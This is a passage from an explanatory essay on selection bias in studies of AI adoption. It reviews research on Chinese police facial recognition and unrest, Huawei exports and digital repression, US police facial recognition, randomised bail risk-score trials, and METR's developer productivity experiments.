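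The separate parts of the index give some support to this reading. The decline was clear for election monitoring, which covers whether foreign observers came, whether the government kept some out and whether they alleged fraud. Facial recognition has little bearing on whether a government admits observers. The decline was also clear for peaceful elections, which is surprising if the cameras were good at preventing riots. The part that includes banning or harassing opponents showed no clear change. When the researchers counted only "smart city" deals, in which governments are the explicit buyers, the fall in the overall index shrank to 0.21 (0.24), too small to distinguish from zero.

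Imports of American AI were associated with a similar but less certain decline of 0.67 (0.36), so the association, if real, may not be specific to Chinese technology. In another comparison, one of the 21 countries that imported more than the median amount of Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. If the six transitions had been distributed at random among the 44 countries, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would occur about 11% of the time.

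The researchers are less cautious in their introduction, which says the findings imply that China's technological rise "may enhance and beget more autocracies abroad". Three of them, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, go further in a popular article, *China is Exporting its AI Surveillance State*, writing that China's integration with the developing world appears to be making regimes less liberal. To support that claim, a study would have to estimate what would have happened without the technology, as *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* attempts for transfers from Huawei. The evidence on motive makes such a study harder, because it implies that the buyers would probably have become more repressive anyway.

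### Choosing a better comparison product

A comparison product should be useless for watching protesters but bought by the same agencies that buy surveillance cameras. Steam turbines meet only the first condition. Power companies buy them, while police forces and city governments buy cameras, so turbine purchases are a poor guide to whether security budgets are growing. Fire engines would be a closer match in a country where one interior ministry runs both the police and the fire service. If the ministry buys more of both in the same year, it may simply have more money. If only its spending on cameras rises, the explanation must be specific to cameras, though it could still be crime. Chinese procurement records allow a similar comparison between AI contracts signed by the police and by other agencies.

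A poorly matched comparison product can be falsely reassuring. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026), a paper on experiments with simulated people, recommends running placebo tests on an outcome that reflects the hidden differences between groups. It warns that if those differences barely affect the outcome, selection bias will look smaller than it is. Turbine sales, for example, could be equal across regimes even if security budgets differed.

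The opposite mistake is to choose a product that also serves the suspected purpose. Schumann notes in *Importing networked control* that Chinese communications technology often supports both ordinary infrastructure and state control. Suppose a wish to repress makes governments 20 percentage points more likely to buy cameras and 12 points more likely to buy network equipment that can block websites. Comparing the two would show a difference of only 8 points and hide most of the motive's effect on camera purchases.

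Spending more on one product can also leave less money for others in the same budget. If a ministry moves $20 million from fire engines to cameras, the difference between its spending on the two changes by $40 million. Researchers should therefore report purchases of each product as well as the difference between them.

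## Government surveillance: does AI add to repression

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, examine whether unrest in China leads the police to buy facial recognition AI, and whether the AI then reduces later unrest. They find that unrest does lead to purchases, which makes the AI's effect on later unrest much harder to isolate.

The team matched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with a list of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI. The match produced 28,023 contracts with police and other public-security agencies. The list includes camera makers such as Hikvision, so some of the contracts may have involved little AI. The team measured unrest with GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. It records 9,267 protests, demands and threats in Chinese prefectures (the level of government between province and county) from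 2014 to 2020.

### Unrest leads the police to buy AI

When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, public-security agencies bought 0.20 standard deviations more AI in the following quarter (standard error 0.04). That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts for every 18 extra events, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have reacted to it rather than prepared for it.

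A property boom could cause both protests over land and bigger police budgets, so the team also used the weather as an instrument. It combined 18 daily weather measures, such as thunder and visibility, with a record of whether unrest occurred elsewhere in China that day. The team then used LASSO, a method that discards weak predictors, to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The estimate rises to 0.38 (0.08) with this instrument, but it depends on how the procedure randomly splits the data. The median estimate over 100 random seeds is 0.24, which is closer to the ordinary regression estimate and a fairer summary than 0.38.

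Weather alone does not strongly predict local unrest, so the instrument combines it with unrest elsewhere. If the central government responds to tense days by sending money to particular regions, and those regions happen to be thundery, the exclusion restriction fails. This risk seems modest, because the timing and the ordinary regression support the same conclusion. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest, by 0.44 standard deviations. Many of these forces were evidently motivated adopters that bought AI to control protest.

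### Does AI reduce unrest?

Comparing prefectures that have a lot of AI with those that have little would be misleading, because police buy AI where unrest has just occurred, and unrest tends to persist from one quarter to the next. Prefectures with more AI could therefore have more unrest even if the software worked well.

Beraja and colleagues instead look at how each prefecture responds to weather that favours protest. Suppose two prefectures have the same weather while people are protesting elsewhere in China. If AI helps the police prevent protests, the weather should produce fewer of them in the prefecture with more AI. The regression is

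unrest = b₁ × AI stock + b₂ × weather + b₃ × (AI stock × weather) + controls.

"Weather" is the amount of unrest that the instrument predicts, and "AI stock" is all the AI that public-security agencies had bought by the previous quarter. In a prefecture with an average AI stock, a one-standard-deviation rise in protest-friendly weather raises unrest by 0.918 standard deviations. The estimate of b₃ is −0.227, so one standard deviation more AI appears to cut this effect by about 25%, to 0.691.

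The standard error of b₃ is 0.115, which gives a 95% range from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The baseline estimate is significant only at the 10% level, but it is significant at the 5% level when the regression controls for population.

Even taken at face value, the estimate means that unrest depended less on the weather where police had more AI, not that there was less unrest overall. In average weather, one standard deviation more AI is associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. That figure probably understates AI's effect, since police buy AI where they expect trouble, but because it is so small, the case that AI is effective depends on b₃.

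The weather is close to random, but the stock of AI is not, and b₃ depends on both. Suppose rich prefectures buy more police AI, and their residents complain online rather than in the street. Fine weather would then produce fewer extra protests in prefectures with more AI, even if the AI had no effect. The study's controls for income, population and government revenue allow rich prefectures to have more or less unrest in each quarter, but not to respond differently to the weather. To allow for that, the regression would also need a term that multiplies income by the weather.

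The stock also grows over time, so b₃ partly compares later years with earlier ones. If protests everywhere became less sensitive to the weather after 2017, b₃ would reflect that change even if AI did not cause it.

### AI bought by hospitals and schools

One check addresses both problems. Public hospitals, schools and banks also buy facial recognition, and their purchases grew over the same years. If wealth, an interest in technology or the passage of time explained the result, the AI these institutions bought should also appear to reduce the effect of the weather.

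| What varies between prefectures | Change in the weather's effect on unrest | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| AI bought by public-security agencies | −0.227 | 0.115 |
| AI bought by other agencies | −0.044 | 0.030 |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −0.011 | 0.019 |

Beraja and colleagues' conclusion that only public-security AI has the effect depends on the difference between the two estimates, −0.227 − (−0.044) = −0.183. If the errors in the estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.115² + 0.030²), or about 0.119. The difference is then 1.5 standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 13% of the time. With the full set of controls, this falls to about 9%. The errors are probably related, because both estimates use the same prefectures, so the difference could be more or less certain than this. Putting both stocks of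 AI in one regression would show how certain it is.

Even a clear difference would not rule out a planned crackdown as the cause. A local government may buy AI for its hospitals because it likes technology, but not because it is determined to stop protests. A government determined to stop protests may buy police AI, recruit informers and jail organisers in the same year, and the informers may be the main reason protests fall.

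The team tested some versions of this explanation. The weather's effect did not vary noticeably with local leaders' chances of promotion, so ambitious officials are an unlikely cause. Controlling for police hiring left the estimate almost unchanged, at −0.272. Unrest in the previous quarter made no difference either, but one quarter is a poor measure of a struggle that may have lasted for years, and none of these checks measures informers.

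Cameras are a better comparison because police bought them after unrest even more readily than they bought AI, so the stock of cameras should also reflect any plan to crack down. Yet the team found that cameras alone did not reduce unrest. When it measured AI and cameras jointly, a one-standard-deviation larger stock cut the effect of weather on unrest by about 60%. This is the study's best evidence that AI adds something to what equally motivated police could do with cameras alone. It is not decisive, because in average weather the prefectures with more of both had 0.25 standard deviations more unrest. The regression predicts less unrest only when the weather is at least 0.43 standard deviations more favourable to protest than usual.

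### Protests that never reach the news

GDELT counts reported unrest, and Chinese officials can stop reports. Suppose good weather produces 100 extra protests in each of two prefectures. In the first, 40% of them reach the news. In the second, which has more police AI, officials also pressure journalists, and only 30% reach the news. The data would show 40 extra protests in the first prefecture and 30 in the second. That reduction of a quarter is the size of the study's main result, but AI would not have prevented any protests.

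Beraja and colleagues respond that the authorities have generally not targeted news of local unrest for censorship, and that Radio Free Asia's reports give very similar totals. They also find similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. These are good reasons to trust the data as a rough measure of Chinese unrest, but weaker evidence that reporting did not become scarcer in the prefectures that bought AI. If officials there suppressed all three kinds of news, comparing the three would not reveal it. A count of protests from social media posts saved before censors could delete them would be a stronger test.

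### Databases and cameras in Chinese counties

Less unrest could also mean that people are content, so a study of repression should measure what the state does to its opponents. The political scientist Xu Xu does this in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, which examines the Golden Shield Project, a national surveillance programme. The project began with population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and later added street cameras. Most of it did not use AI, although recent phases have included facial recognition.

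Xu argues that dictators buy off the whole population with public services when they can't tell who their determined opponents are. Once they can, arresting a few people is cheaper. The Golden Shield gives police that information. When a petitioner on the watchlist books a train ticket to Beijing, for example, the system alerts the local police, who can stop the petitioner from travelling.

The first test uses about 40 prefectures that won awards from the Ministry of Public Security for completing the first phase of the Golden Shield by 2005. Difference-in-differences implies that their counties then spent 11.6% more on public security than other counties. Controlling for the previous year's spending instead of each county's usual level reduces the estimate to 3.6%, and weighting the other counties to match earlier trends gives 6.9%. The project's cost does not inflate these figures, because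 the central government paid for most of it from a separate budget. But prefectures that won awards for police work may have had unusually keen police chiefs, who would have asked for more money anyway. Public security spending also includes police and court work on ordinary crime.

The second test is more convincing because it uses arrests and because the adopters had less say in whether they took part. Between 2006 and 2012, the ministry and the provinces chose 660 counties and city districts to pilot street cameras. They spread the pilots fairly evenly across China to show the system to other counties, and past political arrests did not predict which places they chose. After the cameras were installed, pilot counties detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties (standard error 0.03). The average county detained 0.13 a year, so if the estimate is right, the cameras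 nearly doubled the number. Across all 660 places, that is about 60 more people detained a year.

A national crackdown could still explain part of this. Most of the pilots finished in 2012, the year Xi Jinping took power, and if pilot counties were more urban, a crackdown that fell hardest on cities would produce the same pattern. Xu found similar results after excluding city districts, and also after excluding Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, which weakens this explanation.

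### Huawei's exports

In *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter (2024) examine whether Chinese technology has similar effects abroad. They use records of 153 projects, worth about $1.6 billion in total, by the telecommunications company Huawei in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Unlike China's exports of facial recognition, these projects were no more likely to go to autocracies than to other countries once the researchers controlled for the recipients' other traits. Huawei sold more to countries that were poorer, had more people or received more Chinese aid.

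The study uses generalized synthetic control to predict how much digital repression each country would have had without Huawei. It measures repression using country experts' ratings. The first two columns of figures below give the main estimates for countries that received at least $1 million, with standard errors in brackets.

| Type of repression | Autocracies | Democracies | Autocracies, difference-in-differences | Autocracies, other Chinese official finance |
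|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking websites | 0.40 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.05) | 0.26 (0.07) | 0.21 (0.15) |
| Shutting down the internet | 0.43 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.14) | 0.28 (0.06) | 0.17 (0.12) |
| Monitoring social media | 0.40 (0.17) | 0.20 (0.14) | 0.04 (0.06) | 0.31 (0.13) |
| Arrests for online content | 0.21 (0.08) | −0.18 (0.18) | 0.13 (0.07) | 0.19 (0.08) |

The average autocracy scores 0.94 for blocking websites and the average democracy −1.28, so Huawei's estimated effect in autocracies is 18% of the gap between the two. The effects in autocracies and democracies clearly differ for blocking and shutdowns, but not for monitoring, where the difference of 0.19 is less than one standard error. Blocking also rises in democracies, by 0.14 (0.06), when the study includes countries that received as little as $250,000.

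Monitoring is the outcome most closely related to surveillance AI, but the evidence of an effect on it is the weakest. In the third column of figures, the effect on monitoring in autocracies almost disappears under difference-in-differences, although Carter and Carter describe their results as substantively unchanged.

The last column is a placebo test. Experts who notice a large Chinese presence might assume that repression has increased, so Carter and Carter looked for similar effects from other Chinese engagement. They report no evidence of this, but their table shows that Chinese official finance was associated with significantly more monitoring and more arrests, and the estimate for arrests is nearly as large as Huawei's. The experts may be biased, or governments may seek Chinese money before they crack down. Some of the finance may also have paid for Huawei equipment, which would make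 the test a poor placebo.

A second check has a similar problem. The researchers hid some years before each country's first project and tested whether the model could predict them. One version, called an equivalence test, assumes that the model's errors are too large to ignore unless the data show otherwise, so a *low* p-value is reassuring. The study's p-values run from 0.16 to 0.33, which means the test did not rule out sizeable errors, but the researchers treat these high values as reassuring.

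The results for blocking and shutdowns are more robust. But communications projects made up 90% of the total project value, and a government does not need AI to shut down the internet. The study provides evidence that digital equipment can expand repression in autocracies, but little evidence about AI in particular.

### Who decides how the tools are used

Sceptics argue that local politics, not the technology, determines what a government does with it. Carter and Carter provide some of the best evidence for this view. Among democracies, they estimated how Huawei's effect on website blocking varied with the rule of law:

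effect on blocking = 0.89 − 1.09 × rule of law.

On an index from 0 to 1, a democracy that scores 0.5 would increase its blocking by 0.34 after buying from Huawei, while one that scores 0.9 would block slightly less. Free media and strong civil society were associated with similar protection. Countries do not acquire these traits at random, and those with good courts differ from others in many ways.

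Steven Feldstein, whom Carter and Carter cite, also found that several governments struggled to operate the repressive technology they had imported. In Uganda, the police put spyware on opposition leader Bobi Wine's phone but needed Huawei's engineers to help them read his encrypted messages.

Citizens also adapt to surveillance. By 2017, the pilot counties in Xu's study were detaining no more political prisoners than other counties. Police may have already jailed most of the dissidents they could find, or people may have learned to hide from the cameras. Fear of surveillance can also make people conceal their opinions, which leaves the government with worse information than before.

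These limits support a weaker conclusion than some sceptics draw. AI can still make a difference even if politics determines how a government uses it. In the earlier example of four cities, AI raised repression only where the government already had a motive, but the increase there was large. To show that AI adds nothing, a sceptic would have to show that the Ugandan police could have read Wine's messages some other way.

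### Facial recognition in American cities

American police forces also choose whether to buy facial recognition, and studies of them reach conflicting conclusions. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used 2016 data to compare 1,136 cities. Police who used the technology arrested Black people at higher rates and white people at lower rates than police in otherwise similar cities without it.

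The study used a "doubly robust" method, which combines a model of which cities adopt the software with a model of how many arrests they make. The method gives the right answer if either model is correct, but both can account only for recorded differences between cities. A police department that already concentrated on Black neighbourhoods might have been quicker to buy the software, and a single year of data cannot show whether the disparity came before the software.

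*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) follows 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and uses differences in when they adopted the technology to estimate its effects. It found that facial recognition reduced homicide and other violent felonies without increasing racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. Tracking cities over time accounts for lasting differences between police departments better than a single year of data does. This finding and the earlier study's could both be true, since the earlier study was not limited to violent offences and officers have more discretion over minor ones.

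The later study appears to use a version of two-way fixed effects regression, which can give distorted estimates when effects grow over time. The larger benefits it reports in cities that adopted facial recognition earlier suggest that the effects did grow. Some cities may also have bought the technology after a temporary spike in murders, in which case murders might have fallen anyway.

It is hard to establish which police forces have used facial recognition. When Boston banned the technology, it said it had never used it, but documents the American Civil Liberties Union obtained showed that its detectives had. In the undergraduate thesis *Facing the Facts*, Taliaferro (2025) therefore studied bans, which have clear dates. Eight Massachusetts cities and towns banned facial recognition between June 2019 and December 2021. After the bans, most types of crime showed no significant change relative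 to other places in the state, though property damage rose and car theft fell. In a thesis on Chicago, Gao found that car theft was lower after the police began using facial recognition, the opposite of the Massachusetts result, and found no link with homicide or assault. When researchers test many types of crime, a few will appear to change by chance, and car theft may be one of them.

City councils also choose whether to ban facial recognition, and councils that distrust the police may change other policies at the same time. A ban has little effect if officers hardly used the software. In Detroit, police used facial recognition nine times in 2025, down 91% from 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Three people had sued the city after the software misidentified them, and a settlement in 2024 led to stricter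 rules. A study that recorded only whether a city had the technology would have treated Detroit the same in 2023 and 2025.

These studies show that the effects of facial recognition on crime and arrests remain uncertain. None of them measures the repression of protest, so they cannot show whether the technology is harmless in a democracy.

### How much AI adds for a government that wants control

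Without AI, a motivated police force in China would probably rely on more officers. Beraja and colleagues found that forces hired fewer police a year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. This suggests that AI partly replaces patrols, and so is partly a cheaper way to do the same thing. It also makes the study's comparison more useful, because prefectures with less AI were hiring more police, and their unrest still seems to have responded more to the weather.

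AI probably expands what a government that already wants to repress can do, though estimates of the effect range from almost nothing to halving the extra unrest that good protest weather brings. The evidence is stronger for digital surveillance in general, because the pilot counties did not simply buy their cameras in response to protests. Much less evidence supports the claim that AI makes governments repressive when they had no wish to be. The clearest effects come from autocracies and from democracies with weak courts.

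The Chinese data on unrest and the Huawei data also predate language models that can read millions of private messages. Older systems could find a face in a crowd, but police still needed people to read what a suspect wrote. If a shortage of readers limited a government's repression, the effect of AI today could be much larger than these studies found. Counting arrests may not reveal it, because a government that can identify organisers early may need to arrest very few of them. Researchers would also have to count cancelled meetings and petitioners whom police turned back at the station.

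## Experiments that separate choosing AI from using it

Chinese police forces, Huawei's customers and American cities all chose their surveillance technology, so researchers had to estimate what these adopters would have done without it. In an experiment, the researcher assigns the technology at random. If a lottery gives AI to half of 400 firms, both halves would have the same average outcome without AI (Y₀), apart from chance differences, so there is no selection bias.

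Random assignment doesn't solve every problem. Firms that agree to enter a lottery may differ from firms that refuse. Some winners may never use the software, and some losers may buy it elsewhere. Some firms may drop out before the researcher can count their staff. The result is also an average over all firms in the trial, including those that would never have bought AI on their own, so it can differ a lot from the effect on firms that choose to adopt it.

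### What to leave to chance

| What chance decides | Who has to agree | What the trial estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI | Participants, who must go without it if they lose | The effect of access, averaged over everyone who entered |
| Encouragement, such as a subsidy or training | Whoever pays for it (participants remain free to adopt or not) | The effect on compliers, who adopt only because of the push |
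| The order in which offices get AI | Managers who have already decided to install it everywhere | The effect of getting AI sooner, until the last office has it |
| Whether a decision-maker sees the AI's advice | The organisation and, in practice, its decision-makers | The effect of the advice on individual decisions |

Because organisations must consent to a trial, trials can study only some motives for adopting AI. A police force determined to have facial recognition will refuse to enter a lottery for access, but it may accept a random place in a queue, since it only has to wait. An encouragement trial lets the force buy the software at once, but a force that would buy it without encouragement is an always-taker and contributes nothing to the estimate. A trial that shows the AI's advice in only some cases needs an organisation that already has the system. Similarly, persuasion experiments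 randomise which people see an AI-written message but not which campaigns decide to write one.

The people affected by the decisions may have no say. In the Utah trial described below, defendants did not know whether the judge had received their risk score. Telling them could have changed their behavior, but withholding this information puts more responsibility on whoever approves the trial.

### Measuring motive and effect in the same trial

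A *doubly randomised preference trial* first randomly divides participants into a group that may choose whether to use AI and a group that may not, then randomly assigns AI within the second group. The figures below are invented and give the average change in staff.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 200 firms free to choose | 80 firms, −10% | 120 firms, 0% |
| 200 firms assigned by lottery | 100 firms, −4.6% | 100 firms, −1.6% |

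Comparing the firms that chose AI with those that declined gives −10 points, which includes selection bias. The lottery gives −3 points, which is the correct average effect for all firms but not for the firms that wanted AI. To find the effect on those firms, we use the share of firms that took AI when they had a free choice, which was 40%. Because chance decided which firms got a free choice and which entered the lottery, about 40% of the lottery firms must also have wanted AI, although we can't tell which ones.

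Eager firms with AI change by −10% and reluctant firms without it by 0%, as the firms with a free choice show. The lottery supplies the two missing numbers:

- with AI: −4.6 = 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (reluctant firms with AI), so reluctant firms with AI change by −1%
- without AI: −1.6 = 0.4 × (eager firms without AI) + 0.6 × 0, so eager firms without AI change by −4%

AI therefore reduces staff by 6 percentage points at eager firms and 1 point at reluctant ones. The eager firms would have cut 4% of their staff without it. If adoption is voluntary, the effect on adopters is a 6-point reduction, twice the estimate from the ordinary lottery.

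The calculation assumes that an eager firm uses AI the same way whether it chose the software or won it. But a manager who chose the software might work harder to prove the choice right. Participants also need to know which option they prefer. PCORI, an American funder of medical research, warns that methods for analysing such trials may not work well when many patients are unsure which treatment they prefer.

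A cheaper alternative is to ask all participants what they want and then randomise them regardless. *Patients' preferences within randomised trials* pooled data from medical trials that did this and found that about 57% of participants had a preference. Those who got the treatment they preferred had outcomes about 0.16 standard deviations better than those who were indifferent. The treatments may have worked better for people who wanted them, or people may have tried harder because they were pleased. But a firm can tell a researcher that it is keen on AI without committing to anything, so its stated preference may not show whether it would have adopted AI.

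*Selective trials* (Chassang, Padró i Miquel and Snowberg, 2012) proposed designs in which participants reveal how much they value a treatment before chance decides who gets it. In one version, each firm states the most it would pay for a year's use of an AI system. The researcher then draws a price at random, and the firm buys at that price if its bid is at least as high. The firm has no reason to lie, because its bid affects whether it buys but not the price it pays.

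Suppose the 160 eager firms among our 400 each bid $25,000 and the 240 reluctant ones each bid $5,000. The researcher draws each firm's price separately, with $0, $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000 equally likely.

| Bid | Firms that get AI | Firms that do not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 120 firms, −10% | 40 firms, −4% | −6 points |
| $5,000 | 60 firms, −1% | 180 firms, 0% | −1 point |

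Among firms that made the same bid, chance alone determines which ones get AI, so each row is a small experiment. Pooling the rows would produce a misleading gap of 6.3 points, with firms that have AI averaging −7% and firms without it −0.7%, because high bidders are more likely to get AI. The prices must also range widely enough that some high bidders don't get AI and some low bidders do. To include firms that would refuse AI even if it were free, the researcher has to offer to pay them to take it.

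Chassang and colleagues were concerned with effort that researchers cannot observe. A reluctant firm may leave free software unused, while a firm that expects to benefit may reorganise its work around it. An ordinary trial averages the two. However, a firm may bid high because it is rich or wants better service for its customers, rather than because it wants to dismiss people, so the researcher should also record each firm's staffing plans before the draw.

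### The judges who saw a risk score in half their cases

The best-known institutional experiments concern an older and simpler kind of algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released before trial. A second formula, which each jurisdiction adapts to its own policies, turns the scores into a bail recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

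Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Its justice council wanted an accurate risk assessment tool but knew that such tools had produced mixed and sometimes inequitable results, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024). The council therefore agreed to a trial that randomized whether the court saw the PSA at each person's first hearing. The judicial officer then either released the person on a signed promise or required cash bail.

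Researchers could calculate the recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it, so they could observe how judges decide without the algorithm and how it changes their decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. The Utah trial randomised defendants rather than hearings, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group.

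| Share of all cases | Dane, PSA hidden | Dane, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| Judge stricter than the PSA advised | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient than the PSA advised | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

In Dane County, the judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation more often after seeing it, by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), but the share of people released hardly changed. When the recommendation was bail, the judge demanded bail in 52% of cases after seeing it and in 43% without it. When the recommendation was release, seeing it reduced demands for bail from 15% to 11%. These changes cancelled out in the total, so counting only releases would have hidden both.

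The judges' own leanings mattered much more than the algorithm. Without the PSA, the Dane County judge was usually more lenient than its recommendation when the two differed, while the Utah judges were far stricter than it. Release rates without the PSA differed by 56 percentage points between the two places, and showing it to the Utah judges changed their rate by only 5 points. The places also differ in their laws, cases and procedures, and in the formula that turns scores into recommendations, so the judges' leanings don't account for the whole gap. But even when the Utah judges saw a recommendation to release someone, they released the person only 28% of the time, compared with 20% when they had not seen the recommendation.

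These results also bear on Toyama's idea that technology amplifies what people already want. Seeing the PSA's advice led the Utah judges to release more of the people it recommended releasing and made almost no difference to the rest. If the PSA had amplified the judges' strictness, they would have followed it only when it advised against release. It made them slightly less strict, perhaps because they had little room to become stricter. Judges who answer to a council testing a reform may also behave differently from officials who bought a tool to justify what they were doing.

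*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) raises the possibility that risk assessments lend legitimacy to officials who make bail decisions. A judge who would have demanded bail anyway might use a high score to deflect criticism. The trial would record no effect, because the decision would be the same in both halves.

### Did better-informed judges make better decisions?

When a judge demands bail, researchers can't see what the person would have done if released without it. Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose the same unknown number of people per 100 in each group would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases 50 of them without bail in the group without the PSA and 53 in the group with it, the PSA has spared three of them from bail. Researchers can calculate this change without knowing how many people would have stayed out of trouble.

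Using this logic, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Following the PSA alone would have been worse, mainly because more people would have faced bail when they didn't need it. The calculation assumes that the PSA affects defendants only through the judge's decision. But according to the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the prosecution and defence lawyers also saw the PSA. The assumption would fail if, for example, a lawyer warned a high-scoring client to behave.

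Danser and colleagues followed cases for two years. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, release without cash bail fell from 58% to 45% when the court saw the PSA. In the PSA group, 28% of people committed new offences before their cases ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The researchers suspect that the PSA predicted risk poorly in Dane County and that bail did little to deter misconduct. They estimate that the bail decision could change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested.

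The PSA's value also depends on what counts as a good decision. In Utah, Imai and colleagues found that the case for showing it to judges grows stronger the more harmful one considers cash bail itself, as one would expect from a tool that leads to more releases.

### Kentucky's return to old habits

An experiment can also end before decision-makers settle into a routine. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and these changes faded as judges returned to their previous habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased.

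The evidence from Kentucky is weaker because the law took effect across the whole state at once. Stevenson could not compare judges who had the scores with similar Kentucky judges who did not, and something else may have changed bail decisions in the same years. The evidence is stronger in that her study covers every judge, including those who disliked the scores, whereas in Dane County a council that wanted evidence invited the researchers in. Her study also follows the judges long enough to show the initial response fading.

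Fading could bias a randomised trial too. A judge who sees the PSA in half of all cases may learn which facts it emphasises and begin to emphasise them in the other half. Decisions in the two halves would then grow more alike, and the algorithm would appear to lose its influence even though it was influencing decisions in both. Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume that earlier assignments do not affect a judge's later decisions. Giving the PSA to some judges and not to others would avoid this problem, but would require many more judges.

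*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds that advice from AI has changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. That finding comes largely from studies of risk scores and may not apply to a language model that drafts a judge's reasons.

### When people refuse to work without AI

Even a randomised experiment can have selection effects if participants choose what gets randomised. From February to June 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a range of 2% to 39%. This result is now historical, since it describes the AI tools of early 2025.

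METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that by then many developers disliked working without AI. More of them declined to take part, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One told the researchers, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

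Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on 70 tasks and 50% on another 30, and all the tasks are equally long. The average saving is 18.5%. If developers withhold from the trial 20 of the 30 tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving among the remaining 80 falls to 10.6%. Random assignment still gives an unbiased estimate for those 80 tasks, but that estimate is too low for the developers' work as a whole.

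METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the ten returning developers 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the true speed-up and calls them only very weak evidence of its size. Some developers failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

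Developers recorded how much they expected AI to help before each task was randomly assigned, which provides a rough measure of their eagerness to use it. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) used these expectations to estimate a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This supports METR's view of the direction of the bias, although no reanalysis can include the tasks that developers never submitted.

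A selective trial might recover some of them. METR could ask each developer how much extra pay they would need to do a particular task without AI, then draw the payment at random. Most developers would presumably give up AI on a twenty-hour task for some amount, which would measure how much they valued using it. METR is considering higher pay and shorter, more intensive experiments. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but the most eager AI users would then be even less willing to join.

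METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the researchers set the task, participants could not hold back the work on which AI helps most. But the pilot compares two AI systems, so it does not estimate the effect of having AI at all, and the result may not carry over to tasks that are harder to measure.

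### What happens outside the trial

Even a fair lottery can mislead if winners affect losers. In the earlier example of ten rival firms, the industry lost 25 jobs, but a trial that chose the five adopters at random would still estimate that AI adds 15 jobs per firm. To detect the loss, a researcher has to randomise whole markets, for example by offering AI to half the firms in some towns and to none in others. The researcher can then compare towns to measure the change in total employment, and firms within a town to see which of them gained. This works only if firms in different towns do not compete, which rules out most software companies and banks.

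Effects can also spread inside a firm. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but the gains did not fully translate into higher output or employment for the firms. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and colleagues sent back a larger share of the changes. An experiment that times one programmer's tasks would not capture these delays in review. Adoption was not randomised, so firms that adopted early may have been changing in other ways.

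Some changes take longer than any trial is likely to run. It may take five years for an office to lose the staff who know how to decide a difficult claim without software, and longer for a profession to stop training them. By then the comparison office, which started without AI, will probably have bought it.

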